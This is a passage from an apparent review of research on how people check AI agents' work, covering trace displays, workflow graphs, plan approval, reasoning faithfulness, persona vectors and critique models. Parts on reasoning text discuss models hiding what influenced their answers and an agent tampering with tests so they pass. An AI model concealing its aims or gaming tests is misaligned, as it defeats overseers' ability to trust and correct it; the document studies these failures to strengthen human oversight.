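Participants who accepted wrong answers often defended them by pointing to the agent's process. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the task similarly. Others called the steps logical and concluded that the answer must be correct.

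The aquarium task shows why this inference fails. A sensible process is to open the ticket page, find the prices, multiply by four and subtract the cost of the passes. An agent that guesses the youth price goes through the same steps, so at that level of detail its work looks the same as a correct run.

Suppose that 20 of 100 runs are faulty, and that the process looks reasonable in 76 of the 80 sound runs and 18 of the 20 faulty ones. Of the 94 runs that look reasonable, 18 are faulty, or about 19%. A reviewer who sees a reasonable process may feel that they have checked the work, even though the chance of a fault has fallen only from 20% to 19%.

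Reading the process helps when the approach itself is wrong. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had skipped a required check of whether a review's author had a child. Another said the flowchart helped find errors only when a step rested on a wrong overall assumption. A summary of steps can show that a step is missing, but usually not whether the agent carried out a step correctly.

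Supporting evidence misled people in a similar way. A participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the display had evidence for every criterion they could think of. Another participant pointed out that reviewers who follow the citations retrace the agent's path and never see the sources it didn't open. Several participants praised the lists of assumptions because these hinted at other paths the agent could have taken.

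### Faster checking with the same number of misses

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the most useful features into one interface. It showed the requirements and assumptions beside the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. It marked each requirement with a green tick if met, a yellow question mark if unknown, or a red cross if contradicted.

Twelve new participants from a large technology firm each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks across participants, which they had not done in the second study. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

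| Measure | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |

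The counts in the first two rows come from the paper's averages for each kind of verdict. Accuracy rose slightly because participants rejected two fewer right answers. They caught exactly as many wrong answers as before.

The paper reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18. The effect on the time taken to recognise a wrong answer was −0.65, a medium saving, but the 95% confidence interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero, so there may have been no saving. When participants missed an error, their confidence rose by 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88).

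The change in confidence matters more than the 41 seconds. With the standard trace, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a colleague who rechecked the low-confidence verdicts would have had a good chance of finding the mistakes. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. The average confidence for missed errors comes from only 11 verdicts per interface, so the result needs repeating with a larger sample, but it's a warning to anyone who plans to use reviewers' confidence to decide what gets a second look.

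The researchers suspect the green ticks added to the false confidence. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own trace, so a requirement got one whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. Participants tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the task in the browser, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

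### Trace2Flow and the value of comparing sources

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had more success with a diagram. Their system, Trace2Flow, turns an agent's finished run into a graph in which each node is an operation and each line shows data passing between operations. Software matches the recorded tool calls to known operations, a language model assembles these into a graph, and then a program checks that the connections are valid. Reviewers can click a node to see its inputs, outputs and settings, and can run that step again.

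Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed office tasks, such as screening CVs or sorting news articles. In the chat condition, they saw the prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress and the finished output. In the workflow condition, they also saw the graph. They recognised that the task had gone wrong in 7 of 23 sessions (30%) in the chat condition and 15 of 23 (65%) in the workflow condition.

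| Error in the run | Recognised with chat alone | Recognised with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted an invented place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

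Every run contained an error, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. The graph could have raised the detection score simply by making people more suspicious. Participants with the graph also remembered more of the agent's steps and answered more questions about the process correctly (82% against 57%), which is some evidence against that explanation. They clearly understood the runs better, but finding out how much of the gain in detection came from that understanding would require including runs without errors.

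Wu and colleagues also used screen recordings to see how people reached their verdicts. Participants who looked only at the output succeeded in 1 of 10 sessions. Many had checked that content was present but not that it was correct. One counted three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, saw the word "fit" in one of the rows, and assumed that the agent had done its job. Participants who looked only at the graph succeeded in neither of two sessions. Those who looked at both but treated them separately succeeded in 4 of 8.

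Participants did best when they cross-checked one source against another, for example by comparing the prompt with the output, or by rerunning a node and comparing its result with the final spreadsheet. Cross-checkers succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions (6 of 10 with the chat alone and 11 of 13 with the graph). Participants chose how to check, so more careful people may have been more likely both to cross-check and to succeed. Even so, people who cross-checked without a graph did about as well as the graph group as a whole. A team that can't build a graph could at least show the request and the output side by side.

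The paper gives no review times, so the cost of the extra detection is unknown.

### VibeTrace and questions about a coding agent's run

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured time in *From Watching to Steering*. Their system, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's run as a graph of actions, such as reading a file, writing code or running a command. It marks failed actions in red and highlights slow or expensive ones. Selecting a node opens the matching part of the conversation and the execution record.

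Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered ten multiple-choice questions, one about each of ten traces from real coding sessions. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Each person answered five questions with VibeTrace and five with the ordinary terminal display of OpenCode, the coding agent on which VibeTrace is built.

| Display | Correct answers | Average time per question |
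|---|---|---|
| OpenCode's own logs | 76% | 99.7 seconds |
| VibeTrace | 95% | 44.0 seconds |

Both differences were statistically significant. But participants were answering multiple-choice questions that each directed them to some aspect of the run, not deciding whether to accept any work. A reviewer of real work has to decide what to ask, and most participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues went wrong at that step. The VibeTrace result is good evidence that a graph helps a developer investigate a known problem, but it doesn't show that a developer would notice the problem in the first place.

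### Why one diagram did badly and two helped

The Magentic-UI flowchart did worse than the other summaries, whereas the graphs in Trace2Flow and VibeTrace gave large improvements. The results conflict partly because each diagram was compared with something different. The flowchart was compared with two other purpose-built summaries, and people could open the full trace in every case. No group had the full trace alone, so the study can't show whether the flowchart was better or worse than no summary. Trace2Flow was compared with a chat and a progress checklist, and VibeTrace with scrolling terminal text. A flowchart might have done better than those as well.

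The diagrams also differed in the evidence they gave access to. Clicking a box in the flowchart opened screenshots that the researchers had selected and highlighted. Each node in Trace2Flow contained everything the step had received and produced, and seven participants said they valued this. Such access plausibly matters, because a reviewer who opens a calculation and finds a price with no source has a reason to doubt the calculation. However, nobody has tested the same graph with and without nodes that open. Access alone can't be enough, since the two people who relied only on the graph in Trace2Flow both reached the wrong verdict.

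The kind of error explains more, and Trace2Flow provides evidence for this within a single study. The swapped articles and the missing spreadsheet changed the shape of the graph. One participant saw two branches and remarked that there "should be a third branch". The invented place in the CV didn't change the shape, and the graph helped only one more person find the error. These comparisons are fragile, with about six sessions in each cell, but they fit the Magentic-UI results, since a guessed ticket price doesn't add or remove a box either. In VibeTrace, red nodes marked actions that had visibly failed, so they wouldn't reveal a silent defect.

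A change in the graph's shape isn't always obvious. In the customer-review task, the agent read the old reviews but never used them to filter the new ones, so a line was missing from the graph. Four of the six people who had the graph overlooked the gap, because noticing it required knowing that a line belonged there.

None of these diagrams would help a reviewer find the error in the sales-report fix described at the start. They would show an edit to the date range, a test run and a pass, just as they would for a correct fix.

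### Approving the plan

A reviewer can also look at the agent's intended steps before it starts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for making such agents reliable, calls this plan preview. It distinguishes plan preview from step confirmation, in which the agent pauses for approval before an action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside its usual scope.

Developers already rely heavily on plans. In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent went on to do, and judged the quality of the code by how good the plan seemed. Checking a plan is much easier than reading code, but it works as a substitute only if people can recognise a bad plan and the agent carries out a good one properly.

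*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both conditions with 248 online participants and six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Half the participants could edit the agent's plan, and an independently chosen half could approve or correct each action as the agent worked. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

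The 127 people who couldn't edit all saw the same plans, so their results are the clearest test of judgement. The ranges below cover two groups of these people, those who later approved each action and those who didn't.

| Task | Expert view of the plan | Participants who distrusted it | Success when the agent ran it without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11–20% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
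| Television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | Good | 3–6% | 95% |
| Flight booking | Good | 13–16% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 19% | 6% |

On average, participants distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the good ones. Their detection rate was therefore about the same as their false alarm rate, which gives a d′ of roughly zero. The flaw in the currency task was easy to miss. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent turned each main step into a single action, so it carried out only one of them. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would have looked correct to anyone who had forgotten it.

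The last column shows that the flawed plan for the credit card usually worked, while the good plan for the trip almost always failed because the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. A reviewer who judged the plan correctly would therefore still have approved the trip.

Letting people edit the plans did not solve this. It raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but participants also edited the good plans, and the average quality of all three fell. On the alarm task, the success rate was 89–95% without editing and 75–82% with it. Over all six tasks, editing did not significantly improve the success rate and slightly lowered the quality of the plans.

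There are no measurements yet of whether records of a coding agent's steps help reviewers find errors. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examines the plan files that developers save alongside their code, and calls the effect of those files on outcomes the most pressing open question. It proposes comparing changes made with and without a plan file by how quickly developers merge them and how often they later reverse them.

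### Confirming steps during the run

Approving each action helped in the one task where the error appeared at a step that people could judge. In that task, a trip to Japan, participants could compare the chosen itinerary with the request before the agent went on. He and colleagues found that success rose significantly, from 6% to 23%, though most trips still went wrong. Outcomes did not improve significantly in any of the other five tasks. Taking part in both stages also made the work more demanding.

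Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies. The choice of strategy had a smaller and less reliable effect on how successfully people stopped or corrected such actions once they were visible.

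An organisation could reasonably adopt plan review just to have fewer problems, but it would be wrong to treat the reviewer as a stronger safeguard against the remaining ones. Chen and colleagues found that whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for their judgement, so reviewers who have a stop button may not use it when they should.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of confirmation as a scheduling problem. Checking only at the end means that one early mistake can spoil everything after it and force a restart, while checking every step uses up the time that the agent was meant to save. In a preliminary study, people repeated a cycle of checking the work, diagnosing the error, correcting it, and having the agent redo the work that depended on it.

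If a run has 20 one-minute steps and step 5 contains an error, a person who checks only at the end has to redo 16 minutes of work, from step 5 onwards. Checking after every fifth step adds three checks but leaves only one minute to redo. *When Should Users Check?* reports an experiment with 48 people in which checks placed during the run shortened the whole task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The saving depends on the person recognising the error at the checkpoint. If they miss it, they have spent time on the checks and still have to redo the work.

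Repeated requests may also make that mistake more likely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity describe approval fatigue, where people get used to the prompts and start approving actions without looking, as a central weakness. It also cites Anthropic's data from deployed agents, in which experienced users let more actions through automatically but interrupted the agent more often.

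## Does it help to show the model's reasoning or internal states?

A log of tool calls shows what an agent did but not why. Many language models also write reasoning text before their final answer, and it often reads like a person thinking aloud. Developers train models to write it because it makes the answers more accurate, but reviewers read it for clues about whether to believe the answers. Eight of the nine users surveyed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said they looked through such text sometimes or often, though the researchers had deliberately recruited people who knew these models well.

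The reasoning shown to a reviewer may be a summary of what the model wrote. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary, whereas DeepSeek's R1 model gives access to the original. A reviewer who reads a summary can therefore miss something important either because the model never wrote it down or because the summary left it out.

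### How closely the text matches the process

A language model computes its answer through large arrays of numbers called activations. The reasoning text it has already written becomes input to this computation, so the text can affect the answer. But the text won't necessarily include everything else that affected the answer. Researchers call reasoning text faithful when it reflects what determined the answer.

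In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found early evidence that models' written reasoning can be unfaithful. The models sometimes wrote it to justify an answer that something else had already determined. Lanham and colleagues then tested faithfulness by asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing the reasoning or replacing it with filler, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) explains. If a mistake in the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

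Another method is to ask a model a question twice, the second time adding a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would mention it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 evaluation by Young, in which the faithfulness of 12 models with publicly available weights ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The two studies tested different models, so the higher figures don't show that faithfulness improved.

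Young found that training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. A result cited in the same paper suggests why: rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. Developers could instead train for faithfulness directly. *Position* (2026) proposes using, as a training objective, tests that change the factor the reasoning named as decisive and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

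How much unfaithful reasoning matters depends on what the reviewer wants to know. A reviewer checking whether an answer is right can still use it, just as they could use a proof that a second model had rewritten. But a reviewer checking whether the system has an unwanted aim, such as getting tests to pass by tampering with them, needs the reasoning to reveal that aim.

### Checking an answer with and without the reasoning

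Palod and colleagues compared the displays that reviewers are most likely to see. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave each of them eight of R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow the reasoning but mostly not enough to solve the problems. They earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. A separate group of 25 people saw each display.

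| What participants saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 46.0% | 25.0% | 60.4% |

Showing the full reasoning reduced false alarms but did not change the detection rate. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.2 with the answer alone to 0.4 with the summary and 0.6 with the full text, which is still poor. According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct, but the table shows that people accepted 54% of wrong answers with or without the trace. With about 100 verdicts on wrong answers per group, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

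An earlier experiment did find the effect described in the abstract. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which used general-knowledge questions, increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Those explanations were not R1's long reasoning traces, and this may explain some of the difference in results.

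Participants' sense of being helped was misleading. When they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of answers and their judgements were right 56% of the time. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time. Confusing reasoning was apparently a weak sign of a wrong answer, and a display that tidied it up could remove that sign.

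Palod and colleagues' main results don't include time per answer. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, but they compared layouts of the full reasoning, with no answer-only group. Their 125 undergraduates each judged ten solutions to school maths problems. They judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with plain text, taking 64.7 seconds on average, and 85.6% with an interactive graph, taking 57.9 seconds, although no pair of layouts differed significantly in time.

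Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a participant who flagged everything would have scored 90%, higher than the score for any layout. The share of errors that people traced to the correct step is better evidence, because they couldn't find the wrong step just by being suspicious. That share rose from 66.1% with plain text to 85.2% with the graph. However, the paper reports the same test statistic for verdicts, error location and time, and at least two of the three are almost certainly mistakes.

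*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) included both sound and faulty reasoning. Fifty people looked for errors in reasoning produced by GPT-5 in six formats, four of which appear below.

| Format | Sound reasoning flagged | Errors traced to the right step | Participants who preferred it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
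| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |

Plain steps performed best on both measures, while the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, did badly on both. Each format received at most 50 verdicts, split between sound and faulty reasoning, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% may reflect a difference of only three or four verdicts. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the direct answer is also at a disadvantage, because it has little working in which to locate an error.

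Showing reasoning can also discourage people from using what they know. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. For each candidate they made a decision, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided again. In the first 20 rounds they had ratings of education and experience. In the next 20 they also had a rating of personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

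| Reasoning shown | Final decisions agreeing with the AI in the later rounds | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The AI was often right, so more agreement isn't necessarily over-reliance. But the smaller gain in accuracy shows that people made less use of the information only they had. Shortening the reasoning didn't solve the problem. Similarly, if the developer in the sales-report example knew when subscriptions renew and the agent didn't, a plausible paragraph about date ranges might make the developer less likely to use that knowledge.

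### Which flaws readers catch

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied how people respond to specific kinds of flaw. They used 400 social situations, each with a picture, a short description and a label from an existing benchmark marking the behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. A model wrote a chain of reasoning leading to a moral verdict, and another model and human annotators checked that the chain was sound. For the flawed versions, the researchers used a model to find a sentence that the verdict depended on, and then made one of three changes:

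- For an omission, they deleted the sentence and smoothed over the gap.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote it to conflict with an earlier step.
- For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

The researchers then checked that each chain contained the intended flaw and no other. Each of the 800 participants saw one chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system with similar ones. Participants flagged 69% of contradictions, 66% of hallucinations and 39% of omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of sound chains. Omissions, the flaw participants noticed least, were the most common type of error when the researchers examined reasoning from six models.

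The researchers varied the tone by changing a few words, using words like "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions and phrases like "without doubt" in confident ones. Participants reported errors in 50% of hedged chains, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones, while trust and agreement hardly changed. These percentages appear to include sound chains, because the average for the three kinds of flawed chain is 58%. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for omissions, so confident wording probably led participants to miss some real errors.

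Trust correlated with agreement across participants (0.82). The correlation alone doesn't show which caused which, but the experiment also varied whether the verdict matched the benchmark's label, which gives stronger evidence.

| Reasoning | Error reported, verdict matches label | Error reported, verdict opposes label | Trust, verdict matches label | Trust, verdict opposes label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
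| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Reversing the verdict on a sound chain of reasoning lowered trust by about 2.5 points, while adding a contradiction to a chain with the expected verdict lowered it by about 1.4. Participants trusted self-contradictory reasoning for the expected verdict more than sound reasoning for the opposite one. This is partly reasonable, because a conclusion that seems wrong is a good reason to suspect the argument for it. The danger for review is that a reviewer who likes the answer will stop looking for errors. With the expected verdict, participants missed nearly half the contradictions and more than two thirds of the omissions.

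### Why a missing step is harder to see

Suppose a choir has £200 to hire a hall from 7 pm to 10.30 pm. The hall's rules set a price of £40 an hour and require a £75 licence for any event that ends after 10 pm. An AI system is asked whether the choir can afford it. Sound reasoning would run as follows:

1. The concert lasts three and a half hours.
2. At £40 an hour, the hire costs £140.
3. The concert ends after 10 pm, so the choir needs a £75 licence.
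4. The total is £215, so the choir can't afford it.

Now take three flawed versions, each of which ends by concluding that £140 is within the budget.

| Flaw | Step 3 in the flawed version | How a reader could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "The concert ends before 10 pm, so no licence is needed." | Compare it with the finishing time in the request |
| Hallucination | "The hall waives the licence for choirs." | Look for the waiver in the rules |
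| Omission | No step 3 | Notice that the licence rule was never used |

The first two versions each contain a false sentence that the reader can check. In the third, every remaining sentence about the concert and its hire charge is true and the arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer could confirm each step and still approve the wrong answer. To find the error, they would have to start from the hall's rules and look for where the reasoning used each one.

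A gap in reasoning isn't always a mistake, because writers leave out steps that readers can supply. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the deleted sentence too obvious to mention, so the 39% could understate people's ability to spot a serious omission. Gaps are harder to judge in a summary, because the reader can't tell whether the model skipped a step or the summary left it out.

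### Noticing an unwanted aim

The experiments above tested whether people could find mistakes, not whether they could tell that a system was trying to do something it shouldn't, so the detection rates don't apply to that second task.

To look for signs of an unwanted aim in a model's reasoning text, reviewers need some idea of how the text relates to the model's behaviour, and people seem to judge this poorly. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took reasoning that two models had written for school maths problems. They chose a sentence, deleted one earlier sentence and had the model rewrite the chosen one. If the meaning changed, they counted the chosen sentence as depending on the deleted one. Eighty participants then saw four earlier sentences and had to pick the one that the chosen sentence depended on.

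Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. More time on a question didn't help, and neither did experience with AI. When at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time. In one problem about a runner's weekly sprints, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the one that gave the distances.

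This test shows that people can't reliably reconstruct how the model got from one step to the next, which a reviewer would need to do to explain why a system acted as it did. It doesn't show that people misjudge whether an argument is sound, because it measured the effect on one later sentence, not on the final answer, and a model could word its next step differently and still reach the same result.

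The text may also omit what the reviewer is looking for. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that separates faithfulness from monitorability because reasoning can appear faithful and still omit key factors. Suppose an unwanted influence appears in the text 20% of the time, the top of the range in Yanda Chen and colleagues' hint tests, and a reader notices 60% of those mentions. The reader would then detect 12% of cases. A hint is only a stand-in for an unwanted aim, so the real figure could be very different, but the reader can never detect more cases than the text reveals. A stated plan to tamper with the tests is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the agent left them alone.

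### Scores computed from activations

One way round the limits of the text is to measure the activations directly. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a display of this kind for people designing their own chatbots. It reads the system prompt, the instructions that set a chatbot's character, and predicts its personality before anyone talks to it. The display covers eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic or sycophantic and honest. For each pair, the researchers built a score as follows:

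1. They had a language model write five pairs of opposing system prompts, such as one asking for compassion and one for detachment, along with 40 questions likely to bring out the trait.
2. A small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 answers. The researchers recorded the activations for each.
3. Another model rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, and the researchers discarded answers that didn't fit their prompt.
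4. They averaged the activations for the compassionate answers and subtracted the average for the detached ones. The result is a list of numbers, called a persona vector, that points from one trait towards its opposite.

To score a new system prompt, the software takes the activations at the prompt's last token (a word or part of a word) and measures how far they extend in the direction of the persona vector:

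s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Here a is the list of activations, b is the persona vector, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. For example, the two-number lists a = (2, 1) and b = (3, 4) give a · b = 10 and ‖b‖ = 5, so s = 2. The software then divides s by the most extreme score the researchers obtained from prompts written to exaggerate the trait. If that score was 4, the chart would show 0.5 for "empathetic". A negative score would appear under "unempathetic".

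The researchers checked the scores by generating prompts that asked for a trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but 56–57% for encouragement and sycophancy and only 34% for hallucination, the score that a reviewer looking for false statements would most want. This check did not test whether the scores matched how chatbots behaved in later conversations.

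Eighty people then designed a chatbot for emotional support and talked to it for up to ten minutes. About half saw the chart. Before that, all of them had predicted their chatbot's traits, and their predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that people need such a tool, but it is only good evidence if the scores are right. They acknowledge that converting people's ratings to the chart's scale may have exaggerated the errors.

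People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. At the end of the session, they trusted their chatbot somewhat more than people without the chart did (5.60 against 5.13, p = 0.042). However, this was the only one of ten comparisons between the groups' survey answers to reach significance, and trust didn't rise significantly more over the session in the group with the chart. The chart had no detectable effect on how often people revised their prompts, what personalities their chatbots ended up with or how confident people were about predicting unintended behaviour.

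The study provides almost no evidence about review, because nobody had to decide whether an answer was right. A score computed from the system prompt also couldn't identify a wrong answer, because it is the same for every answer given under that prompt. At best, a reviewer could use it to decide which chatbots to check more carefully. One participant's experience suggests this might help. They had asked for honesty, saw from the chart that the prompt had not produced much of it, and then caught the chatbot presenting false information.

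## Do review aids prepared by another AI improve human judgement?

A reviewer who struggles to judge AI work can ask a second model for help. For the sales-report fix, that model could write a critique pointing out that the date range still includes its end point. It could offer several verdicts with a reason for each, or split the review into smaller questions, such as whether an order can fall exactly on midnight. Any of these might lead the developer to the renewals. But the second model might conclude that the fix is fine, which would give the developer a persuasive reason to stop looking.

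### Written critiques

In an early experiment at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including both naturally occurring flaws and flaws planted to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, although the measurements suggested that even they sometimes left out relevant knowledge.

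Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to criticise code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The critic seems to have found most of the bugs in those teams, while the contractors reduced false alarms.

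That division of labour is useful as long as the critic finds the bug. Oversight is harder when the second model misses an error or defends it. Later experiments examined this case by separating the items the model got right from those it got wrong.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested which parts of an aid help. Online raters judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An assistant model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Eight groups of raters saw different parts of this output, one saw arguments for opposing verdicts, and one worked unaided.

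The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure and its verdicts were right only about 60% of the time. Unaided raters judged 71.3% correctly where the assistant was right and 61.5% where it was wrong. When raters saw search results and quotations, their accuracy rose to 79.3% where the assistant was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong (64.0%). When they also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% where it was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Only the search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy. A quotation can still help a reader when the assistant has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

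This benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate than they were working alone. A company that tests an aid on newcomers could therefore give its experienced reviewers one that harms their work.

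### Candidate answers and smaller questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested the other two aids on questions where the model GPT-5-mini was unsure. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Splitting the task into smaller questions helped with some factual and reading tasks but made no difference to detecting deception. The model had based its subtasks on the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and included none on whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

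Shi and colleagues revised both aids and tested them on 3,957 items from 8 datasets. Depending on the item, raters answered a factual question, judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, or decided whether a household robot should carry out a task. The 416 raters made 35,613 judgements: three per item without help, three with candidate answers and three with subtasks. The researchers treated the most common answer in each set of three as the answer of a "committee".

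Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the candidate answers:

1. The model writes its three likeliest answers, with a short reason for each, and the software merges duplicates.
2. The rater sees them in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence. This is meant to stop people simply taking the model's favourite.
3. The rater gives a final answer and says how confident they are.

Gemini 3 Flash supplied the subtasks:

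1. The model states the overall objective, splits the item into subtasks and explains why each one matters. The explanation is meant to prevent the gardening problem.
2. It answers each subtask several times. Its confidence is the share of answers in the largest group that agree.
3. The software fills in the high-confidence answers, which the rater can edit, and leaves the rest for the rater.
4. The model then splits unresolved subtasks further or combines the answers into a final response, which the rater reviews.

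Step 2 measures confidence by consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time appears confident. If the model always wrongly answered "no" when asked whether an order can fall exactly on midnight, the developer would find "no" already filled in.

### How a flat average hides lost corrections

Overall, neither aid seemed to do much. The results look very different for the items that the model answered wrongly when it worked alone.

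| Aid | Items | Committee accuracy unaided | Committee accuracy with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Subtasks | Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items, or 653 in every 1,000. Unaided committees were right on about 498 of the 653 items Sonnet got right and 127 of the 347 it got wrong, a total of 625. With candidate answers, they were right on about 546 and 71 respectively, a total of 617. They gained 48 correct answers where Sonnet was right and lost 56 where it was wrong, so the total barely changed.

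Tom's imaginary review aid had the same effect, cutting false alarms but letting more faults through. Candidate answers removed 44% of the 127 corrections and reduced disagreement with right answers from about 155 items per 1,000 to 107. Subtasks raised the total from 625 to 645 but reduced corrections of Gemini's errors from about 132 to 80.

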